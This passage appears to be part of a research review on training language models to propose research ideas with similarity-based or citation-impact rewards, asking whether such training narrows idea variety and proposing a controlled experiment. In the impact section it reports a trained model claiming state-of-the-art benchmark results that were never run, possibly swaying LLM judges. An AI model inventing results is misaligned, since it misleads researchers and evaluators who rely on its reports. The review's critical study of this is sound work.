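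One of their tests is evidence against the worry that a trained model falls back on generic ideas. When they removed all the background papers from the prompt, the trained model's score fell by 6.6 points. Removing only the papers on methods lowered it almost as much. Before training, the papers had hardly affected the score. The trained model therefore adapts its proposals more to the papers it reads. This could also keep its ideas closer to those papers, but nobody measured whether it does.

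Wang and colleagues used supervised training, which encourages a model to cover all the common answers, so even if they had found a loss of variety, it would not have tested the argument about rewards. A test could combine their study with that of He-Yueya and colleagues by training the same model on the same papers with and without a reward, then comparing the variety of the ideas as well as their similarity to the reference.

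### Training for impact instead

A reward can also leave out the reference. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, a model learns to use a paper's research goal and idea to predict its yearly citation rate on a five-level scale from very low to very high. This prediction then serves as the reward for an idea generator. Two different ideas for the same goal can both earn the maximum, so the reward doesn't penalize a valid alternative for differing from the published paper.

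Three GPT models judged whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, 30.66% of the ideas passed before training, 26.61% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.66% after training with the reward. All three judges ranked the reward-trained model first, but GPT-4.1 accepted 81.8% of that model's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

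Some of the improvement may come from how the ideas are written. One research goal concerns *face anti-spoofing*, which means detecting photographs or masks used to fool a face-recognition system. The trained model proposed a detailed architecture and added that it achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although nobody had run any such experiment. The paper presents this output as a success and attributes the positive verdict to the idea's technical detail, but the invented results could also have influenced the judges.

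Predicted citations can favour popular topics, so this reward could also make ideas more mainstream. The study doesn't measure variety either, and its only comparison with training on published ideas is its supervised model.

Other researchers trained SciThinker-4B with a similar citation-based reward. When He-Yueya and colleagues tested it on their insight task, it recovered the references much less well than GIANTS-4B. Giving it both parent papers instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Training for impact and training for similarity may therefore lead to different ideas. But the comparison is limited because SciThinker-4B had learned to write a follow-up to a single paper, so unfamiliarity with the task could also explain the result.

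### Variety can fall without a similarity reward

The best evidence of lost variety comes from a study that didn't use a similarity reward. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to software systems such as an online shop's recommender. They first trained it on past changes that had worked, then used reinforcement learning with a *verifier*, a model that predicts from past successes and failures how useful a proposed change will be. They measured variety by having a language model sort the proposals into families of methods, such as changes to the training objective.

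During reinforcement learning, the number of families fell and the most common family took a growing share. Measures of method variety changed by 18–29%, while measures based on wording changed by only 2–8%. The model still phrased its proposals in many ways, but more of them contained the same kind of idea. Results improved for the most common family and got worse for the rarer ones. The average reward rose on the training task but fell slightly on other tasks.

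A better verifier made the concentration worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers by how often they ranked two proposals in the order of their real gains:

| Verifier's ranking accuracy | Share of the most common family after training |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.1% |
| 0.67 | 58.8% |
| 0.83 | 62.5% |

Balancing the training examples across families hardly helped, probably because some families do earn higher rewards on average, and an accurate verifier identifies them more consistently. Similarly, a similarity judge that recognises matches more accurately might not preserve variety.

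This shows that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's ideas even when the reward measures usefulness. If ideas became less varied after similarity training, the similarity reward would therefore not necessarily be the cause. The result doesn't show that similarity rewards reduce variety in research ideas, since software changes are a narrower kind of idea.

Zou and colleagues reduced the loss by lowering the rewards of proposals from families that usually score well, except for the best proposal from each family in a group. In tests on a real recommender system, the top proposal succeeded about as often with the correction (0.69) as without it (0.68). The chance that at least one of the top three would succeed rose from 0.79 to 0.83, as expected if the proposals had become more varied.

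Such a correction needs a measure of how similar two ideas are, and shared wording is a poor one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trains a model with a reward based on how well its ideas work when carried out. In one variant, the model loses reward for sharing words with ideas from the previous pass through the training data. The average overlap stayed roughly constant during training. Word overlap is useful for tracking repetition during training, but the results of Zou and colleagues suggest that it could stay constant while the methods narrow.

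### When translation researchers changed the reference

Researchers in machine translation have tested whether the choice of reference changes the resulting system. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) developed an English-to-German system twice, guided once by scores against standard references and once by scores against human paraphrases of them. Human judges rated the system tuned to paraphrases significantly higher, even though it scored 5 BLEU points lower on the standard references.

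A team that looked only at the standard score would therefore have rejected the better system. Earlier work found that BLEU can rank finished systems wrongly, but here the references also influenced which system the researchers built. The same could happen if a laboratory chose how to train a model to generate research ideas by measuring how similar its ideas were to one published paper.

The details don't carry over so easily, because paraphrasing a research idea doesn't produce an alternative idea. The closest equivalent would be another sound idea for the same prompt, such as one of the less cited insights that He-Yueya and colleagues dropped from their data. Training on the dropped insights as well would show whether additional references change what the model proposes. Human judges would then need to decide which model is better, as they did in the work by Freitag and colleagues.

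### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured whether a model's repeated answers to the same prompt become more or less varied after training with a similarity reward for research ideas. Some studies have compared novelty, but each comparison has a flaw that prevents a clear conclusion.

| Study | Close to the reference | Close to prior work | Close to the mainstream | Variety for one prompt |
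|---|---|---|---|---|
| He-Yueya and colleagues | Yes | No | Only through likely citations | No |
| Kargupta and colleagues, testing GIANTS-4B | No | Yes, but without its starting model | No | No |
| Salimi and colleagues | Not after training | Rated novelty, partly with selection | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Later papers instead | No | No | No |

The first part of the missing experiment would require no training. He-Yueya and colleagues released GIANTS-4B and their benchmark, and the starting model is public too. One could give both models the same 300 test prompts, collect 32 ideas per prompt from each, and group the ideas that propose essentially the same method. People would have to check a sample of the groups, since a language model might group ideas wrongly because of their wording.

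Counting the groups is not enough. Suppose the untrained model proposes eight different ideas four times each, while the trained model proposes one idea 25 times and seven others once each. Both have eight distinct ideas, but the trained model has clearly become less varied. A better measure is the effective number of ideas,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2} ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that propose idea $j$. It is 8 for the untrained model and about 1.6 for the trained one. Both models should run at several levels of random variation, because a loss of variety matters less if a simple change of setting restores it without making the ideas worse.

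Lower variety is also harmless if training removes only bad ideas. To check this, experts should judge whether each idea is sound without knowing which model wrote it, so that the distinct sound ideas per prompt can be counted. If the untrained model produces eight ideas, three of them sound, and the trained model produces four, including the same three, training has removed only unsound ideas.

Testing for the other kinds of conservatism would require comparing each idea with its closest earlier paper and counting how often other models and researchers independently propose the same idea. Another test could use the dropped insights. If the similarity reward suppresses valid alternatives, GIANTS-4B should recover the most cited insight more often than the untrained model does, but the dropped ones less often. If it recovers both more often, that would suggest it had become better at combining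 papers in general.

A difference between the two released models would still not show that similarity was the cause. That would take new training runs from the same starting model, with several runs for each condition:

- supervised training on the references,
- reinforcement learning with a similarity reward for one reference,
- reinforcement learning with a similarity reward for the best match among several references,
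- reinforcement learning with a reward that uses no reference idea, such as predicted impact.

The researchers should compare versions that differ from the starting model by the same amount, since a stronger reward could otherwise look more harmful just because it changed the model more. If the single-reference reward and the impact reward reduced the number of distinct sound ideas equally, the likely cause would be reinforcement learning in general. If the loss were clearly larger with the single reference and shrank when the reward accepted several references, the case against single-reference training would be strong. If variety hardly changed in any run, the mathematical argument would still be valid, but it would describe a limit that training of this length doesn't reach.
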